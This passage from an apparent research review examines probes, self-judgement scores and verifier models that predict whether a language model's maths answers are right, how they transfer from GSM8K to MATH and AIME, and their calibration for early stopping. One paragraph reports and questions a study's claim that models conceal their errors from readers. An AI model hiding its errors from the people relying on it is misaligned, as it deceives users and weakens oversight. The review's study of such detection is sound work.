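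Gulati and Wunder report recall at this budget for every model and benchmark. Multiplying by the number of wrong answers gives the counts:

| Model and benchmark | Answers checked | Wrong answers in total | Errors caught, probe | Errors caught, self-judgement | Gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 66 | 80 | 39 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 66 | 107 | 43 | 33 | 9.3 |
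| Llama, GSM8K | 65 | 233 | 53 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Gemma, MATH | 244 | 897 | 228 | 179 | 5.5 |
| Qwen, MATH | 247 | 1,334 | 227 | 209 | 1.3 |
| Llama, MATH | 223 | 2,208 | 222–223 | 176–177 | 2.1 |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases, with a median gain of 7.4 points, and every confidence interval excludes zero. The gains range from 1.3 to 22.5 points, but this spread reflects differences in error rates more than differences between probes. Llama got half of its MATH answers wrong, so even a perfect ranking that flagged 5% of answers could catch only a tenth of the errors. The probe nearly reached that limit, since almost every answer it flagged was wrong. Its 2.1-point gain there represents 46 extra errors caught, compared with 18 for Gemma's 22.5-point gain on GSM8K.

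Because AUROC averages over all budgets, a gain like Qwen's 9.3 points on GSM8K barely changes it. A lead of that size over the whole range from 0 to 5% adds less than 0.005 to the average, and a half-point deficit over the other 95% cancels that. The lead may also disappear at larger budgets. For both Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K, it was indistinguishable from zero once the budget reached 20%.

Part of the probe's advantage may come from training on about 7,000 graded answers per benchmark, since the self-judgement score used none. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same graded answers but using only the self-judgement score, the solver's token probabilities and simple statistics of the text.

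They also used the scores to decide which GSM8K problems should get more computation. Replacing each of Llama's answers with a majority vote over five new samples raised accuracy from 82.5% to 89.5%, correcting 120 wrong answers but making 28 correct ones wrong. When only a tenth of the problems were resampled this way, choosing them by probe score gave 2.2 points more accuracy than choosing them at random, and 1.2 points more than choosing them by self-judgement score. For Gemma, the probe and the self-judgement score did equally well. A low score means an answer is probably wrong, but some wrong answers stay wrong however many times the model retries.

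### New names and numbers

For the milder change, Gulati and Wunder applied the probes they had fitted on GSM8K's training problems to new problems generated from 100 GSM8K templates.

| Model | Probe AUROC on GSM8K | Change on new problems | Self-judgement AUROC on GSM8K | On new problems | Change in solver accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.858 | −0.023 | 0.873 | 0.783 | −4.6 |
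| Llama | 0.813 | +0.029 | 0.697 | 0.694 | −0.7 |
| Gemma | 0.879 | −0.011 | 0.848 | 0.865 | −1.8 |

None of the probes' changes is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals extend about 0.1 either way. The test therefore rules out little more than a collapse, and it could miss a fall as large as LiLaVe's on P2.

The intervals are wide because problems from the same template aren't independent, and there are only 100 templates. These models also get most GSM8K problems right, so a small number of templates probably accounts for most of the wrong answers. Gulati and Wunder conclude that a more precise test needs more templates.

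The largest change in the table is the fall in Qwen's self-judgement AUROC from 0.873 to 0.783, but the interval for that change includes zero, running from −0.208 to +0.016. Familiarity is one possible explanation, since GSM8K may have been in Qwen's training data and its confidence may have tracked which problems it had memorized. Its accuracy also fell the most. Comparing the two scores on the same answers removes some of the noise, and by that measure the probe held up better than self-judgement by 0.067, though this interval also includes zero, running from −0.020 to +0.141. The largest of several noisy changes often looks striking by chance, and Gulati and Wunder are right not to interpret this one.

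Adding more templates of the same kind would not show whether the probe works on unfamiliar problems. Every template started as a GSM8K problem, so a model that saw the original in training has seen the story and the solution steps, even if the numbers are new. A stable AUROC would show only that the probe works with new values in problems that may be familiar. The test also changes names and numbers together, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that solvers' accuracy varied more with new numbers than with new names.

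One comparison did give a clear result. On the new problems, the AUROC of Llama's probe was 0.147 higher than that of its self-judgement score (interval 0.085 to 0.216). Both scores rank the same answers, which removes much of the uncertainty about the templates.

### From one benchmark to the other

Moving a probe between GSM8K and MATH measurably worsens its performance. Gulati and Wunder tested this with the main probe and two variants, a text detector and a controlled probe. The text detector uses seven statistics of the written solution instead of activations: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, whether the solution contains the marker that GSM8K solutions put before the final answer, and the size of that answer. The controlled probe uses the same activations as the main probe, after a correction that removes whatever those seven statistics can predict.

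Each pair below gives the AUROC after training on the benchmark named in the first column, then after training on the other benchmark.

| Tested on | Model | Self-judgement | Main probe | Controlled probe | Text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma | 0.848 | 0.879 → 0.808 | 0.844 → 0.802 | 0.756 → 0.738 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 0.873 | 0.858 → 0.819 | 0.830 → 0.774 | 0.735 → 0.711 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 0.697 | 0.813 → 0.757 | 0.785 → 0.723 | 0.717 → 0.692 |
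| MATH | Gemma | 0.822 | 0.914 → 0.808 | 0.902 → 0.567 | 0.801 → 0.801 |
| MATH | Qwen | 0.848 | 0.888 → 0.763 | 0.873 → 0.624 | 0.802 → 0.772 |
| MATH | Llama | 0.696 | 0.865 → 0.595 | 0.853 → 0.448 | 0.780 → 0.771 |

The main probe's performance dropped by between 0.040 and 0.270, and all six intervals exclude zero. The probe beat the self-judgement score in five of six cases when trained on the benchmark it was tested on, but lost to it in five of six when trained on a different one. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, where self-judgement is weak. Someone with no labels from the new benchmark would usually do better to ask the model whether its answer is right than to use the probe.

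The probes trained on MATH rank MATH answers very well, so the activations there contain information about correctness that the weights learned on GSM8K fail to extract. The difficulty of MATH doesn't make its answers hard to rank, either. When Gulati and Wunder split the MATH results by model and by the benchmark's five difficulty levels, error rates ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%, but the MATH probe's AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.936. Within a single level, being able to distinguish easy problems from hard ones also helps a probe much less. However, the MATH probe was trained on all five levels, so its results don't show how a probe trained only on easy problems would do on hard ones.

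These results conflict with LiLaVe's. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and the same two benchmarks, but LiLaVe transferred better from GSM8K to MATH (0.84) than from MATH to GSM8K (0.72), while Gulati and Wunder's probe transferred better from MATH to GSM8K (0.757) than from GSM8K to MATH (0.595). Which benchmark makes the better training set must therefore depend on how the researchers built and trained the probe.

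One reason may be that the probes were trained on few wrong answers. Piotrowski and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, but Gulati and Wunder took only one, at temperature 0. Their GSM8K training sets contain only about 370 to 800 wrong answers per model, compared with 1,300 to 2,100 for MATH, and the probe is a network with 4,096 or 8,192 inputs. A probe trained on so few errors might well learn peculiarities of GSM8K. But Llama made the most errors on the GSM8K training set, and its probe's performance still fell the most on MATH, so the shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation.

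The choice of activations may matter too. Gulati and Wunder's probe reads the 32 attention heads that work best on the training benchmark, which may not be the heads that transfer best. In *DECK* (2026), probes' results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, didn't predict which layers would transfer to a different question set, SelfAware. Probes trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 on held-out TriviaQA questions at all four layers tested. On SelfAware, the probes at layers 8 and 24 worked weakly, and those at layers 16 and 32 failed.

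A model's accuracy can differ between a probe's training and test problems even when both come from the same benchmark. Llama got 31% of MATH's training problems wrong but 49% of its test problems, perhaps because it had seen more of the training problems before. If nothing else changed, a probe score of 0.8 that was calibrated on the training problems would mean a 65% chance that Llama's answer to a test problem was right. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration figures that would test this.

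### Removing text statistics made transfer worse

Removing cues such as solution length and digit count made the probe transfer worse from GSM8K to MATH for all three models, although a probe that relied on those cues would seem less likely to transfer well. Without them, the controlled probe's score fell by 0.335 for Gemma, 0.249 for Qwen and 0.405 for Llama, far more than the main probe's. Llama's score on MATH was 0.448, about six standard errors below 0.5, so its probe had a slight tendency to rank wrong answers above correct ones that is unlikely to be due to chance.

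The way the correction works suggests why. Let $F$ be the activations and $X$ the seven statistics. Gulati and Wunder fit a linear map $B$ that predicts $F$ from $X$ on the training benchmark, and the controlled probe reads what is left over, $F - XB$. With $S$ for the training benchmark and $T$ for the new one, the remainder on the new benchmark is

$$F_T - X_T B_S = (F_T - X_T B_T) + X_T\,(B_T - B_S)$$

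The first term on the right is what would remain after a correction fitted to the new benchmark. The second is an error that grows with the text statistics. For example, an activation might rise by 0.02 per word in GSM8K solutions but by only 0.005 per word in MATH solutions. For a 300-word MATH solution, the GSM8K correction would then subtract 6 when it should subtract 1.5. The resulting error of −4.5 depends entirely on length, the cue that the correction was meant to remove.

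Gulati and Wunder present this as a possible mechanism but have not tested it directly. Testing it by refitting the map on MATH would take little effort. Refitting requires solutions and their activations but no correctness labels, because the map predicts activations from text. If the refitted correction recovered most of the loss, the explanation would be right.

The text detector lost at most 0.030 when transferred in any direction. After training on GSM8K it reached 0.771 to 0.801 on MATH, far better than the main probe for Llama and about level with it for Gemma and Qwen. Taken together, its seven statistics kept the same relationship to correctness across school and competition problems, though a single cue such as length could reverse. The detector is still a weak fallback, because the self-judgement score beat the transferred detector in four of the six cases, and the detector was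 clearly better only for Llama on MATH.

### Numerical precision and reply length

The move from GSM8K to MATH also changed the models' numerical precision and reply limit. On GSM8K the models ran with 16-bit weights (bf16) and could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 8-bit weights (FP8) and up to 4,096 tokens on MATH. Gulati and Wunder probably lowered the precision to save memory. They used a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes, and Gemma's 12 billion parameters take up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits and half that at 8. Longer replies need more of the remaining space. Gulati and Wunder stress that their results therefore measure the combined effect of the new benchmark, precision and reply limit.

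Numerical precision probably contributed little. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B, and applied each one to activations computed with other batch sizes and in other 16-bit and 32-bit formats. When the probes read the end of a prompt, their accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point and their AUROC by at most 0.0005. During generation, their verdicts changed far more often, mainly because rounding had led the model to write different words. The probes flipped 12.9% of their verdicts where the words differed, compared with about 0.1% where they matched. Gulati and Wunder's probe reads the end of a judging prompt, where Khatri found little change.

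Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, and none of the formats was FP8. *DECK* comes closer to testing FP8. It compared Llama 3 8B's activations at 4 bits, which is coarser than FP8, with those at 16 bits for the same text. Their average cosine similarity was 0.98 (1 means the same direction), and a correctness probe on the last layer gave the same result with either. Neither study used mathematics, but both suggest that rounding is unlikely to explain a loss of 0.1 or more.

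Lower precision can also change the solver's solutions. Even at temperature 0, only about 47% of answers were identical when Gulati and Wunder repeated a run. Different solutions would hurt a transferred probe's performance only if they contained different kinds of error, and nobody has checked whether they do under FP8.

The reply limit affects which answers enter the data, because Gulati and Wunder exclude answers that it cuts off. On the GSM8K test set, this removed 12 of Llama's answers and none of the other models', so a higher limit would have made almost no difference there. On MATH, it removed 534 of Llama's 5,000 answers. Many of those would never have finished, since in a separate trial Llama still ran past 12,288 tokens on 37% of the problems where it had hit the limit. A limit of 2,048 tokens on MATH would have removed more of the long solutions and possibly changed every AUROC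 in the lower half of the table.

The new problems are still the most plausible main cause of the losses. Running GSM8K again in FP8 with the longer limit would show how much the other two changes matter.

### How many new labels a probe needs

Refitting the main probe on MATH raised its AUROC on MATH by 0.106 to 0.270 over the probe trained on GSM8K, but it used 6,853 to 7,415 graded MATH answers per model. Gulati and Wunder didn't try smaller samples and leave that to future work, so the number of labels needed to adapt a GSM8K probe to MATH is unknown. The available estimates come from other tasks.

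The closest study is *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains probes to tell right from wrong steps in solutions to MATH problems and treats each of the seven subjects in turn as new. Its method, AdaST, fits one probe per subject and scores a new step by a weighted average of all seven. It learns the weights from labelled examples in the new subject. Each time it checks the new subject's own probe, it uses examples held out from that probe's training, since the probe would otherwise look better than it is.

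With 50 labelled examples, a probe trained on the new subject alone had an average AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.898 for the weighted average. With 100 examples, the AUROCs were 0.876 and 0.902, leaving out prealgebra, which had too few examples. In counting and probability, combining 25 examples with the other subjects' probes gave 0.892, about the same as the 0.890 from a probe trained on all of that subject's labels. Old probes can evidently save a lot of labelling when the new problems are closely related to the old ones.

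Moving from GSM8K to MATH would probably reduce a probe's performance more than changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. AdaST's subjects all come from one benchmark, with the same style of problem and kind of label. The labels were also unusually clean. A process reward model assigned them, and Li, Wu and colleagues kept only steps that it scored as clearly right or clearly wrong. Each example paired a right continuation with a wrong one, so exactly half the training steps were errors.

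*RAGScope* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for using text features to detect when a model's answer isn't supported by the documents the model was given. A classifier trained on other sources had an AUROC of 0.466 on a new one, worse than guessing, while a simple untrained score had 0.644. Training on 25 labels from the new source gave 0.639. Training on 50 gave 0.665, enough to beat the untrained score, and 200 gave 0.685, only 0.02 more.

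Gulati and Wunder's self-judgement scores are a much higher baseline than 0.644. On MATH, a probe refitted on a small sample would have to score above 0.822 for Gemma and 0.848 for Qwen to be worth using, but only above 0.696 for Llama.

The number of wrong answers in the sample matters more than its total size. A sample of 50 answers would contain about 25 errors for Llama on MATH but three for Gemma on GSM8K, where finding 25 errors would take about 400 graded answers.

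Checking whether an old probe still works also requires labels. With 25 right and 25 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. That sample is large enough to detect a drop like Llama's from 0.865 to 0.595 on MATH, but not one like Gemma's from 0.879 to 0.808 on GSM8K.

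## From school problems to competition problems in reasoning models

The solutions in Piotrowski and colleagues' and Gulati and Wunder's experiments are mostly short and end in a single answer. A reasoning model works through the problem at length before it replies. It reaches an answer, checks it, tries another method and often comes back to the same answer. A probe can score each of these intermediate answers as it appears, and a program can stop the reasoning once a score is high enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built such a probe and tested how well it carries over from GSM8K to MATH and to the AIME exam.

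### Scoring answers along the way

Zhang and colleagues used six open reasoning models. They give the fullest results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

A program splits the reasoning into paragraphs at blank lines. It starts a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which usually marks a new line of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then looks for an answer in each chunk and compares it with the reference answer. A chunk without an answer joins the nearest chunk that has one. If the reference answer is 18, and the model first gets 24, then rechecks and gets 18, then confirms 18 by another method, the three chunks are labelled wrong, right and right.

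The probe reads the last layer's activations at the last token of a chunk, a vector $e$, and computes

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\bigr)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\sigma$ is the squeezing step from logistic regression. This is a network with two layers, but Zhang and colleagues also let their search over settings drop the hidden layer, which leaves logistic regression. The search often did so, including for this model's MATH and AIME probes.

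Long reasoning yields many labelled answers per problem. Zhang and colleagues got 7,379 intermediate answers from 1,000 GSM8K training problems, and about 2,100 of those answers were wrong. Gulati and Wunder's GSM8K probes were trained on at most about 800 wrong answers.

### Good transfer to MATH, poor calibration on AIME

Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes on GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles with multiple-choice answers. Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

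| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |
| AIME | | | 0.80, 0.10 | |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH in both directions. On MATH, the probe trained on GSM8K scores within 0.04 of the probe trained on MATH, whereas Gulati and Wunder's probe for ordinary Llama 3.1 8B fell 0.27 short on the same transfer. The larger number of wrong answers may be part of the reason.

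Zhang and colleagues suspect that models acquire information about correctness during training on long reasoning, because a probe on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on MATH. The comparison is unfair because ordinary Llama gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model. With more data and other choices of activations, Piotrowski and colleagues reached 0.88 on MATH with ordinary Llama, and Gulati and Wunder reached 0.865.

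On AIME, calibration fails much more clearly than ranking. The MATH probe's AUROC is only 0.04 below the AIME probe's, but its ECE rises from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME. The KnowLogic probe has the highest AUROC on AIME but also the highest ECE, so choosing a probe by AUROC alone would select the least calibrated one.

The high AUROC of the KnowLogic probe is probably luck. The AIME test set is the 2025 exam, whose 30 problems gave 323 intermediate answers, only about 38 of them right. Even if those answers were independent, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05, and answers to the same problem are far from independent. The result also did not repeat on the other five reasoning models, where the KnowLogic probe had the lowest AIME AUROC of the three transferred probes on four models and the second highest on one.

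### How much of the error base accuracy explains

The figure of 38 right answers comes from working backwards. At a cut-off of 0.5, the AIME probe had an accuracy $a$ of 0.85, a precision $q$ of 0.37 (the share of accepted answers that were right) and a recall $r$ of 0.38 (the share of right answers that it accepted). These fix the share of right answers:

$$\pi = \frac{1-a}{1 + r/q - 2r} \approx 0.12$$

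The same calculation gives a base accuracy of about 70% for GSM8K and MATH and 45% for KnowLogic. Base accuracy therefore falls from about 70% to 12% when a probe moves from MATH to AIME.

Another short calculation shows how much miscalibration such a fall would cause if nothing else changed. It uses the Brier score $B$, which is the average squared difference between a probe's score and the outcome, counting right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0. For a perfectly calibrated probe on a set where a share $\pi$ of the answers is right, wrong answers score $B/(1-\pi)$ on average and right answers score $1 - B/\pi$. If right and wrong answers keep these average scores on a new set where the share is $\pi'$, the average score there is

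$$\pi'\left(1 - \frac{B}{\pi}\right) + (1-\pi')\,\frac{B}{1-\pi}$$

The ECE is at least as large as the gap between the probe's average predicted probability and $\pi'$, the true share of correct answers. The MATH probe, with a Brier score of 0.14, should assign an average probability of about 0.46 to wrong answers and 0.80 to right ones. Its average on AIME would then be about 0.50, nearly 0.4 above the true share.

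| Probe | Right answers on its own benchmark | ECE expected on AIME from base accuracy alone | Reported ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | about 0.5 | 0.25 |
| MATH | 70% | about 0.4 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic | 45% | about 0.3 | 0.31 |

These estimates are rough because none of the probes is perfectly calibrated even on the dataset it was trained on, but the change in base accuracy is clearly large enough to account for all the miscalibration. The GSM8K and MATH probes did better than expected because they gave AIME answers lower scores, though the scores were still too high. An ECE of 0.28 means the MATH probe's average score on AIME was at most 0.40, down from about 0.7 on MATH.

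The smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a useful check because it rarely solves KnowLogic puzzles. Only 21% of the answers used to train its KnowLogic probe were correct, much closer to its 15% on AIME than its 63% on GSM8K. The probe ranked answers about equally poorly on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.68 on AIME and 0.67 on GSM8K. However, it was well calibrated on AIME, with an ECE of 0.05, and poorly calibrated on the easier GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.36.

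Base accuracy also differs between the AIME probe's training and test problems, as it did for Llama on MATH. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on problems from 1983 to 2024, where 35% of the Llama model's intermediate answers were right, and tested it on the 2025 exam, where 12% were. This drop would help explain why the probe has an ECE of 0.10 even on AIME.

### Stopping at a fixed threshold

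Zhang and colleagues used the MATH probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH test problems, keeping the first intermediate answer whose score exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and left accuracy unchanged. With similar token use, accuracy was 87.4% at a threshold of 0.8 and about 82.5% when every problem was stopped after the same number of answers.

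They did not try this on AIME, but the fall in base accuracy from 70% to 12% suggests how a threshold of 0.85 would perform there. That fall divides the odds that an answer is right by about 17. An answer scored 0.85 on MATH has odds of 5.7 to 1, so the same score on AIME would mean odds of about 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of being right. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the probe lowered its scores more than this calculation assumes. Stopping only at answers with at least an 85% chance of being right would require a threshold of about 0.99.

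The rule also stops the model at the first high score, so every wrong answer along the way is another chance to stop too early. The model produced about 11 intermediate answers per AIME problem, compared with 7 on MATH. If each wrong answer independently had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one in a run of ten would do so about 40% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real wrong answers often repeat one another, but a longer search is still riskier.

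The problem might not show up in accuracy. Stopping at a wrong answer lowers accuracy only when further reasoning would have corrected it, and on many AIME problems this model never finds the right answer. Stopping early on those problems even saves tokens. The problem still harms a user who takes the score of 0.85 at face value and trusts the answer.

Moving a probe from hard problems to easy ones mostly wastes computation. If its scores are too low for the easy problems, the model keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer, and the user loses only the computation that stopping early would have saved.

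Other work on early stopping also suggests that thresholds need checking in each new setting. *TERMINATOR* (2026) retrained the probes of an earlier stopping method on a single dataset for four models. The probes for Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave systematically lower scores than those for Mistral's Ministral models and needed lower thresholds. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a probe that detects questions with no proper answer, rather than wrong answers, and stops the model when it finds one. With a threshold set to limit false alarms, the probe worked on problems similar to the calibration data, but on problems that differed more, it stopped the model on far too many sound questions.

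Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a more successful transfer in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and also tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. The R1 probe stayed well calibrated. On MMLU, stopping R1 when the probe's confidence reached 0.95 saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 0.80 kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. These probes predict which of four options the model will choose, not whether the choice is right. A fall in the model's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself make their probabilities less reliable, and their success is little evidence that correctness probes would transfer as well.

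### Newer reasoning models

The closest follow-up to the AIME test got much better results. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's answers to about 4,000 MATH problems. They applied it unchanged to four attempts at each of 145 problems from the AIME and the AMC, the easier exam that precedes the AIME. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 and its ECE was 0.083. Among methods that didn't use activations, the best AUROC was 0.752 and the best ECE was 0.270.

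Sarfati and colleagues' test differs from Zhang and colleagues' in more than its newer model. It includes AMC problems, which widen the range of difficulty and probably keep base accuracy closer to that on MATH. Sarfati and colleagues also read the activations just before the final answer, when the model has finished its reasoning.

They repeated the test after training Qwen3-8B further with DCPO, a method that also teaches a model to state its confidence accurately. The new probe's AUROC was higher, at 0.929, but its ECE rose to 0.143. After adjustment, the model's stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.125, but a clearly lower AUROC. The probe and the model may have been trained on some of the same problems, in which case the probe would overestimate how often the model is right on other problems.

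The choice of activations matters more in long reasoning than in short solutions. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained small verifiers on Qwen3's activations and measured how well they ranked several answers to the same problem. On MATH problems with Qwen3-4B, a verifier that read activations from the whole reasoning had an AUROC of 0.672, while one that read only those from the text after the reasoning reached 0.884. With the 1.7B model, the figures were 0.669 and 0.736. Li and Zhu suggest that activations in the middle of the reasoning reflect ideas that the model later abandons. A probe trained on final answers alone gets misleading labels for those stages. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by labelling each intermediate answer separately.

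Li and Zhu also tested verifiers trained on GSM8K or MATH on the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench, with Qwen3's long reasoning switched off. At all four model sizes, these verifiers picked better answers than a larger text-based verifier. But they picked a wrong answer from many sets of eight that contained a correct one, and so did a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

Outside mathematics, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes for two recent reasoning models on trivia questions and also tested them on three other sets of factual questions. The probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence.

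### Wrong answers that a calibrated probe accepts

A probe can also be well calibrated and still miss most of a model's errors. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) show this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* for Qwen3 4B and 8B on 35,854 hard problems, most of them from the mathematics collection DeepMath-103k. They sampled 144,000 reasoning traces from each model and drew the training and test problems from the same pool, without overlap. The results therefore show a limit of such probes on hard problems rather than a failure to transfer.

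To find out why a trace failed, Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points along it, usually eight times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success from step $t$. The best chance still available at that step is

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

Taking the maximum over later steps means that a temporary dip doesn't count as failure. Suppose the success rates along a trace are 5/8, 2/8, 6/8, 0/8 and 0/8. The best available chance is 0.75 for the first three points and then zero, so the trace became hopeless between the third point and the fourth. With a threshold of 0.1, this gives three types of wrong trace:

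- In a **capability gap**, the chance is at or below 0.1 from the start, so the problem is beyond the model.
- A **spoiled trace** starts with a real chance of success but loses it partway, for example through a sign error that the model never corrects. Subhnil and colleagues call this a PIT.
- A **near miss** keeps a chance above 0.1 to the end but still finishes with a wrong answer.

The probe is larger than most, a transformer with about 17 million parameters for the 8B model, and it reads activations from two layers at every step of the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. Subhnil and colleagues also built a classifier from eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the answer appears and how long the sentences are. This classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead is statistically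 clear, but it is smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the evidence required to show that the probe uses information in the activations. A classifier that combined the probe with the text features improved on the text features alone by about 0.04.

That result casts doubt on a stronger claim by Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that models conceal their errors from the reader. They based this conclusion on the first step of a solution, where a probe had an AUROC of 0.79 and a classifier based on word frequencies had only 0.59. The text classifier was a weak baseline because it used only word counts from that step. A classifier with better features and the whole trace might close much of the gap.

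Subhnil and colleagues count a wrong trace as missed if the probe's final score is 0.5 or higher.

| Type of wrong trace | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Spoiled trace | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Yet the probe's ECE was only 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. ECE can be this low despite the high miss rates because most traces are right. On the held-out problems, the 8B model got 99,166 traces right and 20,590 wrong, and the miss rates imply that the probe accepted about 16,000 of the wrong ones. If it also accepted every right trace, 86% of the accepted traces would be right. A probe that gave each of these traces a score of 0.86 would be perfectly calibrated for that group, even though it had missed more than three-quarters of the errors.

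The ECE also can't be used to distinguish between types of failure, because it doesn't depend on which wrong traces are in a bin. The wrong traces in the high-scoring bins could all be spoiled traces, and those in the low-scoring bins all near misses, without changing the ECE.

A higher cut-off would catch more errors and flag more right answers, but it wouldn't change the order of the scores. For the 8B model, a random spoiled trace scores above a random near miss 76% of the time. After accounting for trace length, difficulty, answer position and the model's initial chance of success, the gap in miss rates is 12.5 points for the 8B model but only 3.7 for the 4B model. A likely reason for the gap is that a near miss leaves some visible doubt, since restarting it from late in the reasoning still sometimes gives a different answer. After a fatal error, the model may work smoothly towards a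 single wrong answer.

A new attempt could help with spoiled traces and near misses, because they come from problems that the model had a reasonable chance of solving. But the 8B probe accepted about three-quarters of them, so anyone using it to decide when to try again would not retry most of them.

The score also does not drop sharply at the step with the fatal error. For the 8B model, it was 0.035 lower there than at other steps, and only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find that step. No single probe did better than always picking the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace, although an average of five probes did slightly better in one of two versions. The location of the fatal step is itself uncertain, because eight restarts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success.

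The activations contain information that separates spoiled traces from near misses. Another probe used the same activations, but for wrong traces it was trained on the success rates of restarts instead of the final labels. It reversed the order, scoring spoiled traces above near misses only 40% of the time for the 8B model, though its overall AUROC was about 0.025 lower. Its design also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal.

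An indexing error may also have made the probes less accurate. For about half of the traces, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. Li and Zhu's results suggest that activations from the end of a trace are especially informative, so a probe given the correct activations might catch more of the errors.

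## Verifier models trained on easier maths

A probe can use only what the solver's activations contain. A verifier model evaluates the written solution independently, so it may detect a mistake that the solver missed. Training a verifier presents much the same problem as training a probe, because most of the labelled solutions are to GSM8K or MATH problems, while the answers that most need checking are to harder ones.

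### Outcomes, steps and critiques

An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions with the same final-answer labels as a probe. Its developers train a language model to give a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. For a right solution $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log r(x,y^+) - \log\bigl(1-r(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K verifier learned from such labels, as did the two outcome reward models that lost more AUROC than LiLaVe on P2.

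A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes, using GSM8K. Final answers were about equally accurate with either, but outcome feedback alone left more faulty steps in the solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems, creating the PRM800K dataset. Their process reward model chose correct answers more often than an outcome reward model did, both on MATH and on science and maths exams too recent to have leaked into the training data.

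Because human labels are expensive, many developers use Monte Carlo labels instead. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Like Subhnil and colleagues, developers restart a language model several times from a given step. They usually label the step right if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The obvious weakness is that a wrong step can be labelled right if the model later repairs the mistake. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the sixth step contains a plain error but counts as right because some continuations correct it.

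Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained verifiers that respond in words. The simplest version is the self-judgement score with training added: the verifier learns to answer "Yes" for right solutions and "No" for wrong ones. In the fuller version, the verifier first writes a critique of each step. It writes $K$ separate critiques $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and the final score is the average

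$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_k)$$

with $K=32$ in most of the experiments. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the critiques for training with a correct solution in front of it, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues kept only those that reached the right verdict. The verifier itself never sees a correct solution.

### Choosing MATH solutions after training on GSM8K

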